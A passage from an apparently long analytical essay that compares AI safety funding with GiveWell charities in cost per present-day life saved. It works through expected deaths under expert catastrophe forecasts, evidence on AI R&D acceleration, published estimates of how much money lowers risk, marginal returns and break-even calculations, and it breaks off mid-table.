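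With a total risk of 5%, a catastrophe that kills everyone would cause an expected 370 million deaths among people alive today if it happened ten years from now, 285 million if it happened in thirty years, and 120 million if it happened in sixty. The next table gives expected deaths, then expected years of life lost, for other levels of risk.

| Total risk | In 10 years | In 30 years | In 60 years |
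|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.4 million; 0.29 billion years | 5.7 million; 0.15 billion years | 2.4 million; 0.03 billion years |
| 1% | 74 million; 2.9 billion years | 57 million; 1.5 billion years | 24 million; 0.32 billion years |
| 5% | 370 million; 14 billion years | 285 million; 7.7 billion years | 120 million; 1.6 billion years |
| 10% | 740 million; 29 billion years | 570 million; 15 billion years | 240 million; 3.2 billion years |

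If the catastrophe comes in sixty years rather than ten, expected deaths among people now alive fall by about two-thirds, and expected years of life lost fall by almost nine-tenths. People now alive would therefore lose nearly as many expected years of life from a 1% risk in ten years as from a 10% risk in sixty. But the probabilities differ by a factor of 100, which changes the expected loss far more than timing does. Uncertainty about the probability therefore probably matters more than uncertainty about the timing.

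The grid would change if we counted everyone alive at the time of a catastrophe. It would also change if death rates fell a lot, because more people alive today would live to the later dates.

Real forecasts spread the risk over many years, so they fall across several columns. The LEAP experts put 0.3% before the end of 2030, another 1.7 percentage points before 2050 and another 3 between 2050 and 2100. At the midpoints of those periods, about 7.9 billion, 7.1 billion and 3.6 billion of today's people would still be alive. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the expected deaths among them would be

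(0.003 × 7.9) + (0.017 × 7.1) + (0.03 × 3.6) ≈ 0.25 billion,

or 250 million. That is an average risk of about 3% for each person alive now, not 5%. And the experts were forecasting an event that kills more than 10% of people, not one that kills everyone. At the minimum of 10%, the expected deaths fall to 25 million and the average personal risk to 0.3%. The panel's published medians cannot settle where between those two figures the answer lies, and the uncertainty about it is larger than the whole effect of timing.

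### Evidence on the pace of AI

All of these human forecasts predate November 2026, when METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

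The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case.

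Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from the doubling to estimate how much research labor must have sped up. Overall capability depends on both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If better algorithms alone doubled the pace, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times allowing for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to speed up by four to nine times, the square of two to three. Because the easy ideas are found first, Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed today is around ten times. Anthropic's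 staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

If this acceleration reinforces itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the assessment similarly (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). He adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

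Cotra's arithmetic also gives some reason for doubt. If doubling the pace took a four- to ninefold speed-up in labor, doubling it again without more computing power would take at least as large a speed-up, and a larger one as ideas became harder to find. AI might provide that, but it is a lot to assume when predicting a date.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion as METR's. In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that the longest software tasks AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year would take a human expert 3.4 hours (the median forecast). The Forecasting Research Institute notes that before the survey closed, METR had already added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November, METR's staff were finding the abilities of public models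 harder to measure. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing it down.

Forecasters have had to shorten their timelines before. Grace and colleagues found that researchers in 2022 gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060, but by 2023 that date had moved up to 2047.

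Faster progress does not necessarily mean greater danger, though. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, even though it judged that they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. The clearest effect of the new evidence is to shift risk toward the ten-year column. If all of the experts' 5% probability were concentrated ten years from now, the maximum expected deaths would rise from 250 million to 370 million.

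If rapid progress also makes a catastrophe more likely, as the LEAP experts think, the effect is larger. Their forecast implies up to 540 million expected deaths among people now alive in the rapid scenario, compared with about 110 million in the slow scenario. Most of that difference comes from the higher probability of catastrophe.

Some people close to the work go further. Shendruk quotes the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who in September 2026 put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Soon afterward the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. They may know things that outsiders don't, but they are also a small group who chose to work on this danger, and the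 Harvard audience shows that self-selection can skew estimates.

### Reasons to expect a later or smaller risk

Many skeptics think trying to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe is misguided. Weather forecasters have physics and long records, and airline safety figures come from a century of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction. Shendruk calls the usual percentages hunches and argues that averaging them produces another hunch. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that forecasters of this risk "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their guesses more credible than anyone else's.

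The surveys themselves provide evidence for this. Grace and colleagues describe an extreme case in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the form of the question. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower numbers. AI researchers may be less suggestible, but they have no known skill at forecasting, and some of their answers are hard to reconcile. For example, they gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116.

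This objection is strong against an argument that works if the risk is 5% but fails if it is 0.5%. It is a weaker objection to taking the risk seriously, because a lack of data does not make the true number small, and if an estimate of 10% is a hunch, so is an estimate of 0.01%. Shulman and Thornley say that for their purposes it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value, and an argument of that kind can hold even when the exact risk is very uncertain.

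Someone can accept the forecasts and still make a case for long timelines. AI has advanced fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and most of METR's evidence comes from such tasks. Many jobs have unclear goals or slow feedback, and many require manual work. The 2116 date may reflect these difficulties, since researchers gave it after thinking about particular occupations such as surgeon and truck driver. The LEAP definition of AGI excludes physical work, yet the median expert still gave a 20% chance that the panel will not agree that AGI exists by 2100.

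Even very capable AI might not kill hundreds of millions of people, and smaller disasters would probably come before one that killed 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. The median LEAP expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, compared with 2% for the global catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some panelists expect the smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything on the larger scale can happen. Governments have shown they can act. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, and the experts see an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

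How much protection this offers depends on how fast AI progresses. Panelists on both sides agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. If the pace of progress really is doubling, the gap between the first serious accident and the worst one could be short. If progress takes decades, the skeptics' argument is much stronger, and catastrophe becomes less likely as well as later.

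Skeptics can also point out that forecasters with the best records tend to give lower estimates. Superforecasters gave human extinction a sixth of the probability that experts did. But their records cover short-range questions, and nobody has a record of forecasting events like human extinction.

Estimates range from close to zero, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. This disagreement may come partly from what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. A survey taken at one time can't show whether thinking about the subject makes people more worried or worried people think about it more.

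None of this settles the disagreement between the two groups who met after the tournament, one of which put the risk at 20% and the other at 0.12%. If a catastrophe that killed everyone came in 30 years, a 20% risk would mean 1.1 billion expected deaths among people now alive, and a 0.12% risk about 7 million. Seven million expected deaths would still be a serious problem, but a risk that small is much harder to reduce by a given absolute amount at low cost, and in Jones's model the right amount to spend is zero if the risk is low enough.

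## Estimating how much money lowers the risk

The formula also requires an estimate of how much of the risk a given sum would remove. Nobody has measured this, and *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* points out that a randomized trial is impossible because it would require several worlds, each trying a different strategy. Every published figure is somebody's judgment, and some figures come from a different subject.

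### Guessing what a budget would achieve

The simplest method is to name a budget and guess its effect. Robert Wiblin did this around 2017 in a profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers that do good. He estimated that about $10 million a year was being spent on the problem and guessed that doubling the effort would reduce the existing risk by around 1%. He also put the chance of a serious catastrophe at 1–10% over the next 100 years, so a 1% relative cut would be 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. The guess about doubling the effort was the organization's opinion after talking to researchers in the field.

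A larger version of the figure also circulates, in which another $100 million a year cuts AI risk by 1%. A forum writer used this version in an August 2022 post arguing that prioritizing existential risk may require caring about future people. The figure came without a duration, so the writer assumed 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. It was also unclear whether the 1% was relative or absolute, so the writer took it as 1% of a 10% risk, a cut of 0.1 percentage points.

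Lewis took his figure from a paper on biosecurity by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. He assumed that spending $1 billion a year throughout the century would lower the total risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99%, or $100 billion for 0.01 percentage points. For AI this is only a placeholder, since the cost of preventing pandemics is very weak evidence of how well AI safety research works.

Shulman and Thornley offer a way to check such guesses. They imagine an enormous number of worlds that match ours in 2025 in everything we know and vary in everything we are unsure about, in proportion to the evidence. If there is a 55% chance that the next US president will be a Democrat, that happens in 55% of the worlds. They then ask whether a program would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 of every 1,000 worlds. They think a set of measures costing less than $400 billion would, which means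 it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their best estimate is 0.5 percentage points.

At the estimated combined risk of 1.85% per decade, a catastrophe occurs in only 18 or 19 of every 1,000 possible worlds. The program has to prevent one of these catastrophes, or five on the higher estimate, which means removing 5% or 27% of the entire risk. Removing 5% seems plausible for $400 billion, but expecting 27% requires much more confidence in government programs.

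The test also provides little information about AI on its own. The costs Shulman and Thornley list add up to about $320 billion over the decade, and nearly all of it would go to preventing pandemics, including a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion, or about 3%. If AI's share of the effect matched its share of the cost, that $10 billion would cut the risk by 0.003 percentage points. If AI work supplied a third of the effect, the cut would be 0.03 points. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much of the effect comes from AI work, so their figure doesn't support either number.

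### Dividing an assumed total among researchers

Another method starts with the effect of the whole field and divides it among the people working in it. A forum post from September 2023 used this method and measured the effect in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so with 8 billion people alive, averting one saves an expected 8,000 lives if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

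The post tried three models, for a field of about 350 people:

- Growing the field from nothing to its ideal size cuts the risk by 20 percentage points, with diminishing returns along the way. One more career then averts 49 microdooms.
- Growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people cuts the risk by 10 points, with everyone contributing equally. One more career averts 10.
- The existing field already cuts the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of its members account for 90% of that. The average member averts 286, but the median member only 31.

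The figure of 286 microdooms per person comes from dividing an assumed reduction of 10 percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms, by 350 people. The other two answers also follow from the total reduction that the post assumed at the start. The post concluded that one more career averts at least one microdoom, but if those 350 people together cut the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the average would be 0.29 microdooms. The models also assumed that the risk from AI was above 20%, more than four times the 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that the median LEAP expert gave.

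In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026), a first-year university student choosing a career, tried to use skeptical inputs. Hazem assumed that each doubling of the research done so far cuts the risk by 5% in relative terms, a number taken from a comment under an earlier post that had suggested 5–10%. A new graduate would add about 1.7 researcher-years, adjusted for inexperience, to a total of roughly 15,000. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.75%, that averts about 0.06 microdooms, some 800 times less than the 49 in the first model above. Hazem then reduced the result further to allow for the chance that someone equally good would have taken the job.

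Part of that gap arose because Hazem mistakenly attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose 2022 estimate was 25%. When a member of the group pointed this out, Hazem added a correction and warned that other inputs were probably wrong too. With a 25% risk, the same arithmetic gives about 2 microdooms, though the 5% per doubling is still a guess.

### A spending limit mistaken for an estimate

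In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (November 2021), a researcher called Linch asked effective altruists how much they should be willing to pay to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Linch thought they should fund projects that could do it for $100 million, probably hold off for now at $1 billion, and refuse well above $10 billion. Linch worked backward from one project that people had recently come round to funding, then adjusted for how much money the movement might have in future. A friend had reached similar numbers by dividing all the movement's money by the remaining risk and applying a discount.

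These statements are about how much a funder would be willing to pay. In *.01% Fund* (2022), Linch used them to propose a fund that would look for projects able to cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points for $100 million to $1 billion if everything went well. By August 2022 the forum writer comparing causes was using that range as the actual cost of reducing existential risk. A reader objected that being willing to pay a price does not show that anything can be bought for it. For example, GiveWell could offer to fund any charity that saves a life for $500, and there might still be no such charity.

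Linch replied that the range might be about right anyway, but that much of it came from an afternoon of fairly clear thinking. In September Linch added a warning to both pages that the figures were off-the-cuff, that the true cost was more likely higher than lower, and that too many other calculations might come to depend on them. By then there were no plans to start the fund.

The range is a particularly poor guide to AI. The fund would mostly have supported other work, because Linch thought AI safety lacked the "strategic clarity" for this kind of calculation. Linch also could not say with confidence whether the movement's work on AI so far had raised or lowered the risk.

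Another answer to the 2021 question gave a range of $34 million to $340 million, but it provides little independent support because it started from an assumption about cost-effectiveness. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, expected grants from a fund for the long-term future to be 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health grants. The person answering calculated how much those grants would have to lower the risk for this to be true, and said the method was wrong.

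The same discussion includes a far higher figure, $20 billion for 0.01 points. It came from an interview with Cotra, who was then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. But the figure was deliberately cautious and applied to research on responding faster to new pathogens. Open Philanthropy considered AI work more cost-effective.

The next table converts the published figures to a common unit and leaves out Linch's range, which was never an estimate.

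| Source | Risk covered | Basis | Cost of a 0.01-point cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin | AI | Opinion after interviews | $30–300 million, if the extra spending lasts 30 years |
| Shulman and Thornley | Nuclear war, pandemics and AI | The thousand-worlds test | $8–40 billion |
| Cotra | New pathogens | A funder's cautious minimum | $20 billion |
| Lewis | Extinction from any cause | A figure from biosecurity | $100 billion |

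The highest estimate is more than 3,000 times the lowest. The estimates differ partly because they cover different dangers and periods, but much of the spread comes from ignorance about how much spending reduces the risk. Anyone making the present-generation case should therefore show results for several values spanning at least a factor of a hundred. This matters as much for governments as for donors, because Jones's answer about national spending also depends on how effective the money is.

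### Average and marginal returns

A donor needs to know how much an additional dollar would lower the risk, so even a correct figure for the whole field could mislead them. Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) had this problem. It included a 10% chance that alignment researchers would collectively avert a disaster in certain scenarios, and a reader noticed that the calculation did not give the effect of adding one more researcher. Taylor added a correction factor based on how much would be lost if the community were half its size.

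The difference can be large. Suppose that AI safety spending starts at $50 million a year and each permanent doubling cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

| Yearly spending rises | Extra cost per year | Cut in risk | Extra cost per 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| From $50 million to $100 million | $50 million | 0.1 points | $5 million |
| From $100 million to $200 million | $100 million | 0.1 points | $10 million |
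| From $200 million to $400 million | $200 million | 0.1 points | $20 million |
| From $400 million to $800 million | $400 million | 0.1 points | $40 million |

By the end, an extra $750 million a year has cut the risk by 0.4 points, at an average of about $19 million a year per 0.01 points. The next doubling would cost another $800 million a year, or $80 million per 0.01 points. A donor who used the average to predict the effect of that doubling would expect about four times the actual reduction. If every doubling buys the same reduction, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to current spending.

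The assumption that every doubling of spending brings the same reduction in risk is also a guess. In 2022, Todd thought that returns probably diminish in roughly this way throughout, though they might increase slightly over the first $100 million or the first 100 people. Someone who had used the same assumption in earlier cost-effectiveness models said they had applied it only to the first $3 billion or so spent on AI safety.

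Todd also argued that a donation should be judged by the returns on the last dollars the world will spend on existential risk, rather than the next dollars spent today. He expected that spending to total at least tens of billions of dollars over the next few decades, whatever any one donor did. If others will eventually fund the best projects anyway, a donation made now effectively adds to the end of that spending, where he guessed returns would be 10 to 100 times lower than for the first billion. He thought $10 billion might cut existential risk from all causes by one percentage point, and that the next point might take $100 billion or more.

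This argument depends on the money arriving in time. If dangerous AI is five years away, most of what donors would have spent over several decades will come too late, so the effect of an extra dollar should be estimated at a level of funding much closer to today's.

### Current spending

Little money went to AI safety until recently. Wiblin put spending at $3 million in 2015. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and, counting only effective altruists' money, $40 million for 2019. In a later profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, 80,000 Hours put spending on the worst risks from AI at around $50 million in 2020.

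Philanthropy alone is now far above that. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. Its running total then rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, Longview will direct about $354 million that year. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. These add up to nearly $500 million, before counting Coefficient Giving. Some of the money may go to other causes, and some may be counted twice because Longview directs other people's donations, so $500 million is a round figure for the example and could be well off in either direction.

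Government and company spending is harder to add in. The US National Science Foundation's $20 million in safety grants, which Shulman and Thornley call a promising step, is small compared with the $1 billion a year that their list would allow. Companies do a great deal of safety work, but much of it is also product development. A team that gets a model to follow instructions reliably has made it both safer and easier to sell, and it isn't obvious how much of the team's budget to count. Any comparison between two years should use the same counting rule for both.

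Going by the figures for philanthropy, spending has risen about tenfold since 2020, or 3.3 doublings. In the example above, cutting the risk by another 0.01 points would have cost about $3.6 million a year at the 2020 level of spending and would cost about $36 million a year now. An estimate from 2020 or earlier could therefore make a donation today look ten times as cost-effective as it is, even if the estimate was right at the time.

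The true decline may be smaller than tenfold. In 2017 nobody could experiment on AI systems much like the ones that now cause concern, so some research that is possible today was impossible then at any price. The risk may also look larger now than it did then, which would make the same proportional reduction worth more. Neither effect has been quantified, but both are reasons to treat the tenfold figure as a rough guide.

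Funding for AI safety may grow. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support spending of $37–100 billion a year across a broad range of causes. If 5% of the $37 billion went to AI safety, yearly spending on it would rise from $500 million to $2.35 billion, and the next dollar would be worth about a fifth of what it is now.

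The field may not be able to absorb that much quickly. Hazem cites figures from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Its applications are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers who end up working in the field grows only 1.25-fold. New organizations would create more positions for researchers, but EA Funds, which is launching a fund for early-stage projects, notes that new organizations take time to build and need small grants before they can use large ones. So the next dollar might achieve very little at a well-funded, established group, but much more if it helps a good new one start.

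### When safety work does nothing or does harm

Most of these estimates assume that more safety work reduces risk. Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazem's post, said the model's biggest omission is the possibility that safety work does harm. He thinks much past safety research made AI easier to commercialize and so sped up its development. He also suspects, less confidently, that work on today's models crowds out research that would matter more for superintelligent ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that even worthless research does harm by taking up attention, and that exaggerated reports of progress encourage false hope.

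If they are right about some of the work, the expected cut has to include the bad outcomes:

expected cut = chance of any effect × (chance it helps × size of help − chance it harms × size of harm)

A 2023 model from the research organization Rethink Priorities, which compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk, provides inputs for this estimate. For a small AI project, its default settings give a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good. Suppose a project would avert 100 microdooms if it succeeded and add 100 if it backfired. The expected reduction is then 3.6% × (70 − 30), or about 1.4 microdooms. If backfiring were twice as harmful, the expected reduction would fall to 0.36 microdooms, and if it were two and a half times as harmful, the project would increase the risk in expectation.

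Considering only the case where the project succeeds would overestimate its expected benefit about seventyfold. Most of the error comes from ignoring the chance that the project has no effect, but only the chance of harm could make the project harmful on average.

A critic thought the model's settings were too pessimistic because they gave an AI project costing more than $8 billion only about a 3% chance of success. According to a reply, the modelers doubted how much money could achieve by itself. But the settings are placeholders that users can change.

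Hazem suggested a simpler version, with a 90% chance that each doubling of the field cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected cut is then 8%, which barely changes the answer. Dickens was not sure that adjusting the inputs was the right response. He preferred that people stay out of AI safety until they could explain why earlier work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it. This is good advice for choosing a project, because a 10% chance of harm averaged over the whole field could hide a few kinds of research that are mostly harmful. But a cost-effectiveness estimate still has to include a number for harm, and leaving it out is the same as setting it to zero.

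### Why there is no GiveWell for AI safety

Donors have asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone ranks AI safety charities the way GiveWell ranks global health charities. Respondents said no, citing problems with cost-effectiveness estimates in this field and the fact that nobody had taken on the job. The closest work one respondent knew of was a set of models that the forecaster Nuño Sempere made in 2021. Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates, but its method differs from GiveWell's and it advises people giving more than $100,000 a year.

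GiveWell can rely on trials that compare deaths with and without a treatment. In AI safety, the best available substitute is to measure an earlier result, such as whether a project produced the research it promised or whether a company adopted it, and then guess how much that matters. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* recommends lowering an estimate in proportion to the number of people, or steps, that success requires. Even a project's cost can be hard for outsiders to estimate. One respondent made a quick model of a benchmark for testing how AI systems treat animals, and someone familiar with the project said it had cost about a tenth of what the model assumed.

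Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, argued in 2011 that an estimate built from guesses should be combined with a prior, meaning what you would have expected before seeing the estimate. The weaker the evidence, the closer the final answer should stay to the prior. In GiveWell's experience, the more closely it examined an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. GiveWell would therefore not necessarily recommend only AI safety groups, as some people think it would, if its only goal were to save as many living people as possible.

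In a hypothetical example, a donor's prior is that cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points costs about $10 billion, give or take a factor of three. A charity calculates a cost of $100 million, give or take a factor of ten. Averaging the two estimates on a logarithmic scale, weighted by their reliability, gives about $4 billion, forty times the charity's figure. A donor whose prior was $1 billion would end up at about $630 million. With evidence this weak, the final estimate depends mostly on the donor's prior.

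## Calculating the cost of each life saved

A donor who gives equal weight to everyone alive today wants to know whether a dollar saves more people through AI safety or through malaria nets. Nobody has measured what AI safety work achieves, so a useful first step is to work out how much it would have to achieve to match the nets.

### The break-even formula

If a charity saves a life for C dollars, then M dollars will save M ÷ C lives. If the same money instead lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all N people alive, the expected number of lives saved is the cut in probability times N. Setting the two equal gives

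required cut in probability = money spent ÷ (charity's cost per life × world population).

People on the Effective Altruism Forum once did this calculation for $500 million, which would have roughly doubled Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI safety at the time. A charity that saves a life for every $5,000 would save 100,000 people with that money. To save as many in expectation from a population of 8 billion, spending it on AI safety would have to reduce the probability of human extinction by 0.00125 percentage points, or 1 in 80,000. If the total risk is 5%, that means eliminating 1/4,000 of it.

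Small numbers are hard to judge by feel, even though a cut this size sounds easy to achieve. One person in the discussion estimated the actual cut in extinction risk by multiplying four guesses: an 80% chance of AGI within our lifetimes, a 5% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe, a 10% chance that such a catastrophe means extinction, and a 1% share of the problem solved so far by the funder's money. If doubling the money solves another 1%, the cut is 0.004 percentage points, about three times the break-even figure. Someone replied that a threefold advantage in such a speculative calculation might not be enough to prefer it to GiveWell's much more careful estimates.

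### What GiveWell's charities cost now

The $5,000 is a round number. GiveWell (2021), last updated in November 2025, estimates that saving a life costs an average of $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with payments that encourage vaccination and $5,500 with malaria nets. These averages cover grants from 2022 to 2024, and costs vary a lot by place. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* gives a newer figure for GiveWell's largest grant so far. GiveWell expects the nets to avert about 67,000 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, at about $4,100 each.

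That figure is still an average, but a donor needs to know the cost of saving the next life. GiveWell rates programs against a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to very poor people. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, puts the Congo grant at roughly 16 times the benchmark, but GiveWell will now fund programs at 6 times the benchmark. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it lowered the threshold from 8 times earlier this year because it expected to have more money.

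If lives saved per dollar are proportional to the rating, saving a life at the threshold costs about $4,100 × 16 ÷ 6, or $11,000. This may be too high as a measure of value, because the ratings also include benefits such as higher incomes. In 2021 Todd used a GiveWell estimate that $4,250 given at 8 times the benchmark did as much good as saving a young child's life. At 6 times, the same amount of good would cost about $5,700.

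The next table reruns the $500 million example.

| Charity's cost per life | Lives the charity saves | Cut needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) | 143,000 | 0.0018 points |
| $4,100 (nets in Congo) | 122,000 | 0.0015 points |
| $5,000 (the round figure) | 100,000 | 0.00125 points |
| $11,000 (rough cost at the threshold) | 45,000 | 0.0006 points |

AI spending has to achieve more to match a charity that saves lives at a lower cost. The required cut in risk varies about threefold across the table, a small range compared with those of the AI estimates.

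GiveWell calls its own numbers "extremely rough". In 2011, it found errors in a published global health estimate it had relied on, which put the figure off by a factor of about 100 (GiveWell, 2017). It has done its own analysis ever since. Before the Congo grant, for example, it compared child deaths in neighboring households on either side of provincial borders where only one side had recently received nets, but nobody can check an AI safety estimate that way.

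### Lewis's estimate

Lewis's 1% risk of extinction per century, spread evenly, is 0.01% per year. Spending $1 billion in one year removes 1% of that year's risk, which lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 7.6 billion people alive, the money saves an expected 7,600 lives at about $132,000 each. At 32.5 remaining years per person, a year of life costs about $4,000.

Lewis's published figures differ from these because he used ranges instead of single values for the inputs. His model gave about 330,000 expected years of life for the $1 billion, or about $3,000 per year of life, but he reported a mean cost of $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The gap probably comes from how the model averaged its results, a problem discussed below.

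AI safety looks expensive next to global health on any of these figures. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (July 2026) set the funder's threshold for health grants at $100 per year of healthy life, and Lewis's cost is 30 to 92 times that.

A commenter on Lewis's post cited an earlier calculation by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which applied the break-even formula to £10,000. To match malaria nets, the money had to cut the risk by 1 in 2.5 billion. The commenter estimated that Lewis's model implied a cut of 1 in 100 billion, which is 40 times too small, though the commenter called it close.

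### The 2022 comparison of causes

An August 2022 forum post compared causes by dollars per human life saved, or the equivalent, counting only current lives.

| Cause | Arithmetic | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 10% × 1%) | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $4,500 ÷ 10 | $450 per human-life equivalent |
| Biological risk | $250 billion ÷ (8 billion × 3% × 1%) = $104,000, then divided by about 100 | $1,000 |
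| Nuclear war | $25 billion ÷ (5 billion × 40% × 1%) | $1,250 |
| Malaria nets and similar | GiveWell's estimate at the time | $4,500 |

The writer expected that spending $3 billion on reducing AI risk would remove 1% of the 10% risk Ord estimated, saving 8 million people in expectation. Luke Muehlhauser, who made AI grants at Open Philanthropy, thought the available projects would achieve substantially less.

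The biological figure started at $104,000 a life. The paper it came from called that estimate conservative, so the writer guessed that the work was 10 to 100 times more cost-effective and used 100, partly because the same work would prevent smaller pandemics, which are more likely. The writer meant to assume that spending on nuclear risk is as effective as spending on biological risk, but divided the nuclear cost by 10 instead of 100. Dividing by 100 would have given $125 a life, the lowest figure in the table, so the ranking of the three risks depends mostly on adjustments that nobody had evidence for.

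The animal figure comes from another post's estimate that animal welfare work is about ten times as effective as GiveWell's charities. That estimate depends on how much an animal's suffering counts relative to a human life. A commenter who gave chickens twice the moral weight of humans had estimated that chicken welfare campaigns were 10,000 times as effective as GiveWell's fund.

Another commenter noticed that the calculation used 8 billion lives for risks spread over a century, although many people alive now will die of other causes first. Correcting for this reduced the expected deaths for the LEAP forecasts from 400 million to 250 million. The same correction raises the AI figure from $375 to $600 per life saved.

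### Todd's break-even price

In an autumn 2021 newsletter, Todd wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities. One percent of 7.8 billion people is 78 million, and saving that many lives at $3,000 each would cost $234 billion. With 8 billion people and $4,100 per life, the break-even price today is about $328 billion.

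This is the most a donor should pay for the reduction, not an estimate of what it costs. Todd's separate guesses about the cost come to about $130 per life saved for the first percentage point and at least $1,280 for the next. He thought $234 billion would be enough to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe this century from Ord's 16% to 15%, since the world was then spending less than $300 million a year on the top priorities.

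### The 2026 career calculator

The first-year student who was choosing a career in 2026 built a calculator that values one more safety researcher at about $5.1 million a year in donations to GiveWell's charities, even though the student assumed a risk of only 0.75%. Most of that value comes from counting people who do not exist yet, so the estimate supports the present-generation case less strongly than it appears to.

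The calculator assumes that 90 billion lives are at stake. The student assumed 3.3 billion births per generation, a 2% chance in each generation that humanity dies out for a reason other than AI, and a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent. That comes to about 82 billion future people, plus the 8 billion alive now. Counting only the 8 billion reduces the value of a researcher by a factor of eleven, to about $450,000 a year.

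The student also raised the cost of a life saved by GiveWell's charities from $4,000 to about $5,400, arguing that advanced AI might soon end poverty and save the same children anyway. That argument fails for a child who would have died of malaria before the AI arrived. Without this adjustment, the researcher's work is worth about $340,000 a year, or 84 lives at $4,000 each. If employing the researcher costs $200,000 a year (an invented figure), each life saved costs about $2,400.

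But with the 25% risk that the student's source gave, the result is about 33 times better, at roughly $70 a life. One choice had therefore made the headline figure eleven times too high for a present-generation case, and an error had made it 33 times too low by the student's own source.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

| Estimate | Money | Cut in risk | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commenter under Lewis's post | $1 billion | 0.1 points | $125 |
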